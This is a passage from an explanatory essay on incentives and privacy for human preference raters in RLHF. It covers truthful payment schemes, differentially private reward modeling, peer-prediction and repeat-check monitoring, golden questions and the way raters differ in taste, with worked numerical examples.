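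The published settings also suit proofs better than real surveys. With 10,000 people and δ = 1/4, they give an ε of 0.001 and a total bill of less than a dollar. If the true parameters and the errors in people's answers are no bigger than 1, the noise on a single parameter would average about 1.9, larger than the parameter itself. Cummings and colleagues point out that a buyer can improve accuracy by spending more. At ε = 0.1 the noise would be a hundred times smaller, but the total privacy loss of 0.2 would cost someone with a v of $100 up to $4 under the paper's assumption, or $20 under the linear formula.

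With the same settings, the theorem holds with up to roughly 10 percent of the 10,000 people answering dishonestly, and that share shrinks as the population grows. A larger share of people held out in Lin and Strulov-Shlain's survey.

### From numbers to clicks

A reward model can use the features that a language model already computes for each response. Let x be the difference between the features of y₁ and those of y₂. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

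$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot x}}$$

Statisticians call this logistic regression. In *Truthful Generalized Linear Models*, Qiu, Liu and Wang (2022) extend the scheme of Cummings and colleagues to a family of models that includes it. They keep the two groups, the added noise and the Brier-type payment. For logistic regression, they state that the fitted parameters converge on the true ones, that nearly everyone can answer honestly and would gain little by lying, and that the total payment again falls to zero.

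The convergence claim appears to be wrong for clicks. Logistic regression has no simple formula for the best parameters, so Qiu and colleagues turn each click into a guess at the score gap and then use least squares. An unadjusted click on y₁ would suggest an infinite gap, so the method first moves each label slightly towards the middle, by an amount that shrinks as n grows. A click on y₁ then counts as a gap of ln(n^δ − 1), and a click on y₂ as minus that amount.

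Suppose the platform asks about a single pair with a true gap of 1, so that 73 percent of raters choose y₁ and 27 percent choose y₂. The average guess is

$$(0.73-0.27)\,\ln(n^{\delta}-1)$$

With δ = 0.3, the fitted gap is about 1.2 for 10,000 raters, 1.9 for a million and 2.6 for a hundred million. More data moves the estimate further from the truth, until it reaches the method's cap on parameter size. For some feature distributions, such as the normal distribution, only the overall scale is wrong and the ranking of responses is still correct. But the proof of honesty uses the same convergence result, so that proof is also in doubt.

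The assumptions would be demanding even with a better estimator. One person's data can change this estimator more than it can change a ridge regression, so the estimator needs a larger ε for the same accuracy. To make total compensation vanish anyway, Qiu and colleagues assume a person's privacy cost is at most about vε⁴. With 10,000 people and δ = 0.3, the total privacy loss per person is about 0.126. For someone with a v of $100, that loss costs $12.60 if costs grow linearly with ε, $1.60 if they grow with ε², and 2.5 cents if they grow with ε⁴. Total compensation for 10,000 such people would be $126,000, $16,000 or $250, respectively. Ignoring constants, the theorem also tolerates only two or three dishonest people out of 10,000.

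Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that honest reporting gives each person the highest average payoff. They say this is because they have not studied closely enough how payments and privacy costs change when someone misreports.

### Flipping labels before the developer sees them

Without payments, private preference learning is much further along. Ray Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, start with randomized response, which protects raters even from the developer. Each label stays as it is with probability

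$$s=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and flips otherwise. At ε = 1, s is 0.73. For the pair with a gap of 1, the share of labels for y₁ then falls from 73 to 61 percent, and a developer who ignored the flips would fit a gap of 0.43. But the developer knows the flip rate and can undo its effect:

$$\text{true share}=\frac{\text{observed share}-(1-s)}{2s-1}=\frac{0.607-0.269}{0.462}\approx 0.73$$

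A developer can't correct for careless raters this way, because nobody knows how many labels are careless.

To train a whole reward model, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues change the quantity that training minimizes. For each noisy label, their loss is

$$-\,s\,\ln P(\text{reported label})+(1-s)\,\ln P(\text{other label})$$

where P is the reward model's own prediction. Averaged over the random flips, this equals the ordinary loss on the true label, multiplied by 2s − 1. It therefore has the same minimum on average. They also analysed the more obvious approach of building the flips into the predicted probabilities, but their error bound for it holds only when ε is above a limit that depends on how large the scores can be.

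The correction makes random errors larger. The error bound for d features and n labels is proportional to

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The first factor is 2.2 at ε = 1, so the developer needs about 4.7 times as many labels for the same accuracy. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, if the range of scores is limited, no method that uses only private labels can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

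Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, follow the errors through to the finished language model. Developers usually train the model to score highly on the reward model, minus a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. The penalty makes quality less sensitive to small mistakes in the scores: halving the error in the reward model cuts the resulting loss of quality to a quarter. Wu and colleagues show that this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that randomized response reduces the effective number of labels to

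$$n\left(\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\right)^2$$

They prove that, for small ε, no method can improve on this rate when the developer sees only private labels. They also prove a good bound for a version that collects new labels during training, but they did not test it because it would take too much computation.

Their experiment used a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and 38,821 preference pairs from a public Anthropic dataset. The third column below shows the results of their formula for that number of pairs.

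| ε | Chance that a label stays unchanged | Clean labels with the same information | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | about 100 | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 62% | about 2,300 | 55.4% |
| 2 | 88% | about 22,500 | 60.7% |

The starting model, which had no preference training, had a win rate of 53.8 percent. With about 2,300 test examples, each win rate could easily be off by a percentage point by chance, so only the result at ε = 2 is a clear improvement. Non-private direct preference optimization reached 70.4 percent, almost 10 percentage points above the result at ε = 2. That gap doesn't measure the effect of privacy alone, because the two models also used different training methods, and Wu and colleagues do not report a non-private version of their own model.

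### Adding the noise during training

A developer that raters trust can keep the original labels and add noise while it trains the reward model. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that the extra error from this method is roughly proportional to 1/(εn), compared with 1/(ε√n) for randomized response at small ε. With 10,000 labels, the first is about a hundred times smaller, ignoring constants and the number of features. In their tests on artificial data, with 1,000 to 10,000 labels, adding noise during training also gave smaller errors than randomized response.

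Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, argue that privacy noise should go only into the reward model. They keep a pretrained network fixed and train only a final layer that turns its features into a score. They train this layer in small steps, limiting how much one record can affect each step and adding noise to each. The language model never trains on the preference data. It writes several candidate responses, and the private reward model picks the best. This selection uses no new private information, so it adds nothing to the privacy loss.

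Training only the reward model privately has two advantages over training the language model privately. A single record can change a language model a lot if the model gave the response a low probability, so the cap on each record's influence often applies and distorts the training. When only the last layer of a reward model is trained, each record's influence is already limited. The developer also uses the data only once, whereas a pipeline that trains both models privately has to split either the data or the privacy budget between them.

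Cho and Sun bound the loss of quality by a sum of two terms, where η is larger when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weaker:

$$\frac{\eta d}{n}+\frac{\eta d}{n^2\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term comes from having limited data, and the second comes from protecting privacy. Ignoring constants, the privacy term is smaller once n exceeds 1/ε², which is only 100 records at ε = 0.1. With randomized response at the same ε, the developer would need about 400 times as many labels, however large the dataset was.

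In simulations with 1,000 records, ε = 1 and a strong penalty, Cho and Sun's method missed 43 percent of the possible improvement over the starting model. Private direct preference optimization missed 480 percent, and a pipeline that trained both models privately, each on half of the data, missed 106 percent. A figure above 100 percent means that the model ended up worse than it started. With a weak penalty and only 100 records, however, private direct preference optimization did better than their method. Cho and Sun also report that their method beat existing private methods on Anthropic's dataset with the language model Gemma-2B-IT, at every privacy level they tried.

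The guarantee covers the prompt and both responses as well as the label, because its main purpose is to protect chatbot users, whose prompts may describe an illness. It would also help raters who write their own prompts. But it protects only one record at a time, and a rater may contribute hundreds.

### Protecting everything a rater contributes

Zhang and colleagues show that randomized response works badly for protecting raters rather than single labels. To give a rater with m labels a total guarantee of ε, the platform has to randomize each label with a budget of only ε/m. With 50 labels and a total ε of 8, each label stays unchanged with probability 0.54.

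With these numbers, Wu and colleagues' formula implies that the 50 noisy labels together contain about a third as much information as one clean label. If the same rater had given only one label and used the whole privacy budget on it, that label would have been almost as good as a clean one. A platform that uses randomized response to protect whole raters should therefore hire many people and ask each for very few labels.

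Zhang and colleagues propose a different method for a developer that can see the original labels. At each training step, it works as follows:

1. The developer picks a group of raters and calculates, for each one, the average change to the model that the rater's labels call for.
2. A noisy test checks whether most of these averages are close together, and training stops if they aren't.
3. The developer drops raters whose averages are far from most of the others.
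4. It averages the remaining changes, adds noise and updates the model.

As each rater gives more labels, the raters' averages become more stable and lie closer together, so less noise is needed to hide any one of them. For a fixed number of raters who each give m labels, the error bound falls in proportion to 1/√m, whereas with randomized response it grows with √m.

The method works less well if the developer buys the same number of labels from fewer people. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, at ε = 8, the researchers' measure of noise rose from 0.086 with 5 labels per rater to 0.189 with 50. A simpler method, which puts a fixed cap on each rater's influence, had noise of 0.531 and 0.750 respectively. At ε = 1 and 50 labels per rater, the new method had no advantage over the simpler one.

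The losses in model quality were large. The experiment used 1,800 raters who gave 50 labels each, and GPT-4 compared the trained model's summaries with the starting model's. At ε = 3, every private method won less than half of the comparisons, so private preference training made the model worse. Raising ε to 8 increased the new method's win rate on Gemma-2-2B from 39 to 63 percent, but it also allows one rater's labels to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of almost 3,000.

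Paying for that much privacy would also be expensive. For a rater with a v of $100, the linear formula gives a cost of $800, or $16 for each of the 50 labels, compared with $3.33 for four minutes of reading at the median advertised rate of $50 an hour.

The step that drops outliers assumes that raters differ mainly by chance. If a few raters consistently prefer blunt answers while most prefer polite ones, their averages could be far from the rest, and the method would drop them.

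### How noise weakens agreement payments

The earlier calculation of how randomized response weakens the bonus-penalty payment assumed that every label was noisy and that ε was 1. It extends easily to other cases. (The result combines two formulas and is not a published finding.) The payment multiplies a rater's own label by the labels of peers, and noise on either side shrinks the expected gain from honesty by a factor of 2s − 1, so

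$$\text{expected gain with noise}=(2s-1)^k\times\text{expected gain without noise}$$

where k is 1 if only the peers' labels are noisy and 2 if the rater's own label is noisy too.

Which value of k applies depends on who may see the labels. A platform that only wants to stop raters from learning about one another can add noise to the peers' labels and compare them with its clean copy of the rater's own. At ε = 1, honesty then keeps 0.46 of its original expected gain, compared with 0.21 if raters' labels flip before the platform sees them. To restore the original gain, the bonuses and penalties have to grow by these factors:

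| ε | Only peers' labels noisy | Rater's own label noisy too |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 17 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Larger bonuses wouldn't raise the average payment if raters could owe money, because the noise makes honest raters earn them less reliably. But a platform that never charges raters has to add a constant to each payment to cover the largest penalty. In the earlier example, where honesty earned 11 cents on average, that constant was $2. At ε = 1, with all labels noisy, it rises to about $9.40. The developer also needs about 4.7 times as many labels to train an equally accurate reward model, so the total bill would be about 21 times as large.

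Larger bonuses also don't make pay a better sign of who is honest, since they magnify luck as much as the reward for honesty. On the sushi data, a typical honest rater needed roughly 400 labels before their average payment was clearly above zero. At ε = 1, the rater would need about 1,900 labels if only the peers' labels were noisy, and about 8,800 if the rater's own labels were noisy too. A rater who gave 8,800 labels at ε = 1 per label would have no meaningful privacy left.

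Raters would also have a reason to turn the noise off. If peers' labels are noisy, a rater who secretly sends clean labels more than doubles their expected gain, from 0.21 to 0.46 of what it would be if no labels were noisy. If many raters did this, the developer would correct for flips that had never happened. For the pair with a gap of 1, the corrected share for y₁ would be 100 percent, which implies an infinite gap. The rating software would therefore have to flip the labels itself, in a way that raters couldn't switch off and the platform couldn't undo.

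Payments based on a fitted model avoid much of this. The scheme by Cummings and colleagues adds the noise to the model's parameters without changing average payments. But the buyer has to see everyone's original answers.

### Combining payments with private training

A scheme for preference labels would have to combine payments, hidden privacy costs and private training on clicks. *Truthful High Dimensional Sparse Linear Regression* (Zhu, Manseur and colleagues, 2024) comes closest on payments. Earlier schemes assumed far fewer features than people, whereas a language model may compute thousands of features for each response. Zhu and colleagues allow many more features than people, provided that only a few of them matter. Their scheme still needs numerical answers and assumes that privacy costs grow no faster than ε³. Wu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Cho and Sun all train on clicks,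 but none of these three papers covers paying raters or whether raters are honest.

A platform could try to combine the two lines of work by splitting its raters into two groups, training a private reward model on each group's labels, and scoring every rater against the other group's model. Cummings and colleagues note that other private training methods could replace their own, so Cho and Sun's might work. The honesty guarantee would need a new proof, because a reward model trained with a cap and a penalty is unlikely to be exactly right on average.

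Such a scheme would also give raters less incentive to be honest as the platform learned more. In the earlier peer prediction example, either 85 or 45 percent of raters preferred y₁, and an honest label earned about 6 cents more than a lie. Suppose an existing reward model has narrowed the possibilities to 70 or 60 percent, and raters know this too. The forecasts implied by the two possible labels then differ by only about 1 percentage point. The advantage of honesty falls to about 0.02 cents, and the platform would have to multiply its payments by about 250 to restore it. Without that increase, a rater who would give up even a tenth of a cent to keep a preference private would do better to lie.

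## Paying for effort as well as honesty

In the schemes for buying private data, people already have the answer they are selling, so the buyer only has to compensate them for lost privacy. A rater has to work to form an opinion, so the payment must also make that work worthwhile. The buyer can't see how much effort the rater chooses to make, a problem economists call moral hazard.

### Effort in peer prediction

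*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) models raters who dislike effort and choose how hard to work. Each task has a right answer, which the platform never learns. A rater who makes no effort is right half the time, and one who makes an effort is right with probability p. This probability can differ between raters, and the platform doesn't need to know it.

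The payment is the multi-task one described earlier, with a bonus for matching a peer on the same task and a penalty for matching across different tasks. When the two possible answers are equally common, which a platform can ensure by shuffling the order of the responses, a rater with accuracy p and a peer with accuracy q earn on average

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

A rater who clicks at random has p = ½ and earns nothing. Two raters who are both right 80 percent of the time each earn 0.18 per task. If one of them is right only 60 percent of the time, the other's payment falls to 0.06. Effort therefore pays only if other raters make an effort too.

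Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that it is an equilibrium for everyone to work hard and report honestly, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. In another equilibrium, nobody reads anything, but they show that this equilibrium essentially disappears if each task has some chance, however small, of going to a trusted rater who works honestly. A platform could achieve this by mixing in a few expert labels, although the formula implies that with very few experts the payments would have to be very large.

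Preference labels don't have right answers in this sense. The more popular response can count as the right one in the model, but then a rater whose tastes usually differ from the majority's has a p below ½ and loses money by working carefully.

### The smallest bonus that pays for reading

Suppose the pairs are short, so that careful reading costs a rater only 10 cents more than a random click. A careful label matches a peer's 70 percent of the time, and a random one matches 50 percent of the time. If the platform pays a bonus B for each match, careful reading is worthwhile when

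$$0.7B-0.10\;\ge\;0.5B,\qquad\text{so}\qquad B\ge\frac{0.10}{0.20}=\$0.50$$

With a bonus of exactly 50 cents, a careful rater earns 35 cents a label on average and keeps 25 cents after the cost of reading, the same as a random clicker. The platform has to pay slightly more than 50 cents to make careful reading more profitable than random clicking. For the longer pairs in the first example, where careful reading cost 78 cents more than a click, the bonus would have to be at least $3.90.

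Adding noise to the peers' labels to protect their privacy raises the bonus required. If those labels pass through randomized response at ε = 1, a careful label matches a peer's noisy label only 59 percent of the time. The smallest sufficient bonus rises to about $1.08, and average pay rises from 35 to 64 cents a label.

The 70 percent also depends on the peers being careful. If a third of them click at random, a careful label matches 63 percent of the time and the bonus has to be at least 75 cents. A bonus that is only just high enough when all raters are careful is therefore too low as soon as a few stop reading.

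### Checking raters against an expert or against themselves

Instead of using peers, a platform can have an expert label a sample of each rater's pairs, or slip some pairs in twice and see whether the rater gives the same answer. Liu and colleagues compare these two checks. If η is the share of labels that a rater gives carefully rather than by coin flip, the chance of passing either check is

$$\frac{1+c\,\eta}{2}$$

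where c measures how much the check reveals about carefulness. For an expert check, c is the average of 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½), where p and pₑ are the chances that a careful rater and the expert prefer y₁. For a repeat check, c is 1 − δ, where δ/2 is the chance that a careful rater contradicts their own earlier answer.

On the pair with a score gap of 1, 73 percent of people give the same answer. An expert check on this pair has a c of 0.21, so a fully careful rater passes 61 percent of the time and a random clicker 50 percent. If careful people almost never contradict themselves (δ = 0.02), a fully careful rater passes a repeat check 99 percent of the time. To tell a fully careful rater from one who is careful 80 percent of the time, with a 5 percent chance of error in each direction, the platform needs about 5,700 expert checks on pairs like this one, but only about 60 repeat checks.

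Liu and colleagues estimated how divided people are on the pairs in four public preference datasets, then calculated the fewest errors any expert check could make, even with perfect knowledge of those divisions. On three of the datasets, judging one rater reasonably reliably took 100 to 500 labels. The fourth, Skywork, needed far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that can afford to have experts review several hundred of a rater's 1,000 weekly labels might as well hire the experts to do the labeling, but it would then need a way to check the experts. Repeat checks made fewer errors than the best possible expert check over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on the PKU dataset, where opinion is often evenly split.

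But the datasets supplied only the preference probabilities, so the researchers assumed values for δ, and careful people may contradict themselves much more often than 1 percent of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. If all of them were careful both times, δ is 0.64 and c is 0.36, and the platform would need about 1,900 repeats instead of 60. This was a small test, and participants could answer "about the same", which may have lowered the figure. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that in several widely used datasets, the typical rater, and not just a few unreliable ones, gave clearly different scores to very similar cases.

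With a c of 0.36, repeat checks would still be better than expert checks on close pairs. On a pair where 90 percent of people agree, an expert check is better, with a c of 0.64.

### How pay should follow the checks

Liu and colleagues consider two simple ways of tying pay to the checks. A bonus contract pays a fixed extra sum if the rater passes enough checks. A linear contract pays a certain amount for each check passed.

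If raters care only about average pay and could end up owing money, a linear contract works perfectly with a single check. The amount at stake per label has to be at least twice the cost of care divided by c. In the example above, a match rate of 70 percent makes c 0.4, so the amount is again 2 × $0.10 / 0.4 = $0.50. With repeat checks, the amount would be $0.20 if δ is 0.02 and $0.56 if δ is 0.64.

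Most people dislike having their pay depend on luck, and the company has to pay them extra to accept it. More checks reduce the role of luck. Liu and colleagues measure how far the company falls short of an ideal in which it could see each rater's carefulness directly. With n checks, the shortfall is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{I\,n}\;\text{ for a linear contract},\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n\log n}}\;\text{ for a bonus},\qquad I=\frac{c^2}{1-c^2\eta^2}$$

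Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 cuts the shortfall to 25 percent of its original size under a linear contract and to about 44 percent under a bonus. The researchers prove that no contract shrinks the shortfall at a faster rate than the linear one.

The bonus does worse because raters adjust to it. Someone who is passing comfortably can take a little less care and hardly affect their chance of the bonus, so they will keep cutting back until they run a real risk of missing the threshold. Earlier research had found that bonuses approach the ideal extremely quickly, but under the assumption that people choose among a few fixed levels of effort.

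Linear contracts also depend more on the quality of the check. For a rater who is careful 90 percent of the time, raising δ from 0.02 to 0.64 cuts I from 4.3 to 0.14, so the company needs about 30 times as many checks to get the same result.

Liu and colleagues used a model to calculate the company's payoff on the four datasets, with δ = 0.02 and assumed formulas for effort costs and risk aversion. Repeat checks generally came closer to the ideal than expert checks, with the largest advantage on PKU. Linear contracts improved faster than bonuses as the number of checks grew. The researchers report the same pattern for other values of δ, but they did not test either contract with raters.

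### A lazy rule that passes

A repeat check catches random clicking, but a rater who always chooses the longer response will choose the same one both times and pass every check. A careful rater passes at most 99 percent of the checks, and perhaps only 68 percent, so a company that pays for consistency would pay the lazy rater more. The model leaves this out because it assumes that careless labels are coin flips.

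If the platform shows a rater the same pair twice, swapping the two responses the second time catches anyone who always clicks on the left. The platform could also add a paragraph to the shorter response before showing the pair again, but then a careful rater might reasonably change their mind.

Expert checks would catch raters who always pick the longer response only if experts don't favour long responses themselves. On pairs with a score gap of 1, a careful rater agrees with the expert 61 percent of the time. If the expert chooses the longer response more often than that, a rater who always picks it will agree with the expert more often than a careful rater does.

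In 2025, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan proposed a payment framework for comparisons called Acyclic Peer Agreement in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*. Their model lets raters choose both how hard to work and whether to be honest. They define three properties that a good scheme should have: "uninformed equilibrium incompatibility", "ω-Bayes–Nash incentive compatibility" and "effort competitiveness". The names suggest that raters shouldn't be able to settle on labeling without looking, that honesty should be an equilibrium, and that effort should pay. The researchers hope to prove that their framework can satisfy all three, but these guarantees are still conjectures. Even a proof might not rule out the length rule, because someone who compares the lengths of two responses has looked at them.

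### Questions with known answers

A golden question is a pair with a known answer, which the platform hides among the ordinary pairs. It can catch a rater who follows the length rule if the shorter response is clearly better. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a good golden question looks like any other question and has an answer that almost everyone accepts. If raters can recognise the golden questions, they can save their effort for those. Dasgupta and Ghosh raise the same worry about students who grade one another's work, who might try hard only on the assignments that test their grading.

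To find suitable pairs, the golden-questions researchers picked the ones on which an existing reward model was most confident. They then recruited 90 people on Prolific, a platform for online studies, and asked each to choose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were golden questions. Everyone received a base payment, and those who got both golden questions right received a bonus of half that amount.

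For 45 people, the two golden questions were ordinary pairs with a clear answer. The other 45 saw the same pairs with an added line telling them which response to select to get the bonus. The table shows how people did on the other seven pairs, which also had fairly clear answers.

| Type of golden question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair with a clear answer | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
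| Pair with an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both types of golden question separated more accurate raters from less accurate ones. The researchers conclude that ordinary-looking questions do this better. But with 45 people in each group and seven pairs per person, chance could easily explain the four-point difference. The experiment also doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone was offered one. A group with the same golden questions and no bonus would have tested that.

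The bonus gave people a fairly good reason to read rather than click at random. Someone who clicks at random gets both golden questions right 25 percent of the time, while someone with a 95 percent chance of getting each one right gets both right 90 percent of the time. The difference in their expected bonuses is about a third of the base pay.

Golden questions use pairs that an existing reward model already gets right, so they test raters where the developer needs them least. A rater can pass by skimming for the obviously harmful response and guess on the difficult pairs. Platforms also need many golden questions, since raters can learn to beat a small set. The researchers suggest between a few tens and a hundred.

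Raters can also pass quality checks by asking a chatbot. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies people who are paid to check an AI's answers but can simply accept them. If the AI is right 98 percent of the time, careful checking improves only one answer in 50. If checking an answer costs the rater 10 cents, the reward for each correct answer must be at least $5 to make checking worthwhile, or $20 if the AI is right 99.5 percent of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that any payment based only on accuracy has to grow without limit as the AI's mistakes become rarer. Their result also applies to payments based on golden questions or on agreement between independent raters.

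One way to reward raters for checking an AI's answers is to plant mistakes in them. If the platform makes the AI give a wrong answer on one task in ten and pays $1 for each correction, a rater who checks carefully earns an extra 10 cents per task on average, however good the AI is. This works best when the platform supplies the AI and can make it fail on purpose. A rater who secretly pastes pairs into their own chatbot is harder to deal with, because the platform then has to find pairs that chatbots get wrong, know the right answer to each, and find new ones as the chatbots improve.

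### Checking users against a known gap between two models

Developers also collect preference labels from people who use their chatbots and occasionally see two responses side by side. Nobody pays these users or chooses their questions, so golden questions and repeats aren't practical. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest having a stronger and a weaker model write the two responses. If careful users choose the stronger model's response with probability μ, a user who is careful a share η of the time chooses it with probability

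$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\eta\left(\mu-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With a μ of 0.74, a careful user should choose the stronger model about 37 times in 50, while someone clicking at random would choose it about 25 times. The method estimates how attentiveness varies across all users, uses this to estimate each user's attentiveness, η, and drops the labels of the least attentive users.

Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each, using a reward model in place of a careful person. They removed the 20% of users who seemed least attentive and trained a language model on the remaining labels. Its win rate against the starting model was 1 to 6 percentage points higher than without the filter in all four tests. When the same model wrote both responses, μ was 0.5 and the filter made no difference.

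A user's choices alone can't show whether the user is careless. Someone who picks the stronger model 60 percent of the time might be fully careful and ask questions on which it is only slightly better, or might be careful only a fifth of the time and ask questions on which it always wins. To separate these cases, Cai and Li assume for most of their analysis that μ is known and the same for everyone. But under that assumption, a user would look careless for asking simple questions that both models answer well, or for preferring the weaker model's shorter answers. If the stronger model usually writes more, someone who always picks the longer response would look very attentive.

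They also suggest rewarding attentive users with credits or badges. That would give users a reason to guess which model is stronger instead of saying which response they prefer.

### One bonus for raters who differ

So far, everyone has had the same skill and the same cost of reading. In general, the smallest bonus for matching a peer is the cost of care divided by how much care raises the chance of a match. Suppose a platform has equal numbers of four kinds of rater:

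| Rater | Matches when careful | Cost of care | Smallest bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 70% | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Slow reader | 70% | $0.30 | $1.50 |
| Less skilled | 58% | $0.10 | $1.25 |
| Quick expert | 80% | $0.05 | $0.17 |

With a bonus of slightly over 50 cents, the slow readers and the less skilled raters do better by clicking at random, and their random labels make it harder for everyone else to find a match. The bonus would otherwise seem enough for the typical raters and the quick experts, but by Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula, careful reading then earns a typical rater only about 6 cents more than a random click. That is less than the 10 cents it costs, so the typical raters stop reading too. The quick experts keep reading, but it now earns them less than 6 cents and costs them 5.

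A bonus of $1.50 makes careful reading worthwhile for everyone, at an average cost of $1.04 a label. Paying each group its own smallest bonus would cost an average of 56 cents, but a quick expert would then gain by reading slowly during a trial period to qualify for the slow reader's bonus, which is nine times as large. Dismissing everyone who needs a bonus of more than 50 cents would be cheaper, but it would remove slow readers whose judgment is as good as anyone's, including many who read in a second language.

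Besides paying larger bonuses, a platform can get better labels by writing clearer instructions. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, report that clear rules and higher pay both improve performance. Clear instructions can make careful work easier for every rater, and the platform doesn't need to know who is slow. They help most when a label has to follow a standard, such as which response is safer, and less when the developer wants the rater's own taste.

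### What monitoring reveals about a rater

Golden questions intrude the least on privacy. Almost every careful person answers them the same way, so a correct answer reveals little about the rater's tastes or politics. In an expert check, by contrast, somebody reads the rater's real opinions, possibly hundreds a week.

For a repeat check, the platform has to know that two labels came from the same person, so it can't collect them anonymously. The second label also adds to the rater's privacy loss. If each copy goes through randomized response at ε = 1, the total loss for that pair is 2. The noise also weakens the check. A careful rater with a δ of 0.02 would seem consistent only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a random clicker. The rating software could instead randomly flip both copies or leave both alone. The check would then work as well as it did without noise,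 but the platform would see exactly when a rater had changed their mind.

An estimate of how careful a rater is can itself be sensitive. A drop in consistency may mean that the rater is ill, exhausted or working a second job. If the platform calculates these estimates from the original labels, adding noise later to the reward model does not hide them.

Privacy losses can affect either base pay or the bonus. Suppose a rater would give up 5 cents a label to avoid having their screen recorded. The recording runs whether or not they read carefully, so it doesn't change the bonus needed. The platform has to raise base pay by 5 cents a label or lose the raters who mind most. But if the rater would give up 5 cents a label to keep their real preference private, they lose that privacy only by labeling carefully and honestly, so the smallest bonus that motivates them to do so rises from 50 to 75 cents.

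## Raters who disagree in taste or want to steer the model

Two raters may choose different responses because of mistakes or because they want different things from the model. The agreement payments described so far still work when raters make mistakes, because honest raters agree more often than chance, but they work badly for raters with unusual tastes. Some raters may also care more about how the finished model behaves than about their pay, and choose labels to make it behave the way they want.

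### Error, taste and the purpose of a label

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classifies disagreement as noise when it comes from lapses of attention, unclear guidelines or other mistakes, and as signal when raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* adds that some people have no opinion but answer because they were asked. Others have a settled opinion but interpret the question differently. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

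The platform can't tell these cases apart from the labels on a single pair. Suppose four fifths of raters favour a′ over a with a score gap of 1, and one fifth favour a over a′ by the same gap. About 64 percent of all labels will then be for a′, but the share would be the same if every rater favoured a′ with a gap of 0.57. The platform needs several labels from each rater on similar pairs, and it has to know which labels came from the same person, so that it can see whether the same people keep choosing the less popular kind of response.

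Whether disagreement counts as error also depends on what the developer wants the label for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles a label can play in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training on preference labels. A label can extend the designers' judgment, in which case the rater tries to choose what the designers would have chosen, and the designers can overrule the rater. It can be evidence about something the designers don't know, either a fact or what a community thinks. Or it can carry authority, like a vote, because the raters represent the public and the question has no correct answer.

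The role determines whether there is a shared answer for a payment to reward. The examples and recommended roles below are Coyne's.

| Question | Role of the label | Shared answer? | Is agreement a fair check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model right about a medication dose? | Evidence about a fact | Yes | Yes |
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Mainly extension | Yes, the designers' choice | Yes |
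| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a popular song? | Evidence about a community's views | No, only a spread of views | No |
| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer? | Authority | No | No |

For questions like the one about the song, a platform could ask raters what most people in the community think. That question has a shared answer, so a bonus for agreement would no longer reward raters for misreporting their own view. But the developer would learn only which view raters believe is most common, not how many people hold each view.

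Developers often leave the rater's role unclear. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning their InstructGPT model to their own preferences, which makes the labels extensions of the researchers' judgment. Yet they told raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater can't tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or personal judgment, and suggests that such instructions may partly explain why raters agree so little. If their pay depends on agreement, raters have a reason to choose a standard by guessing what other raters will do.

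### How much raters disagree

Overall agreement rates are weak evidence of differences in taste. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) found that human raters' scores matched those of domain experts about 70 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for groups of AI raters. The remaining 30 percent could include both errors and differences in taste. Even two careful people with the same tastes would agree only 61 percent of the time on a pair with a score gap of 1.

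Comparisons between groups are more informative. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to hold conversations with two unnamed models at once and pick the better one. They used these choices to rank 28 models for each age group, ethnic group and political affiliation. A model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked second among British people aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over.

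These shifts may exaggerate the differences in taste, because many of the lower-ranked models were so close that chance could easily move them several places. Participants in the study also declared a tie 65 percent of the time when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10 percent when they chose an overall winner. A platform that doesn't allow ties would turn many of those answers into guesses.

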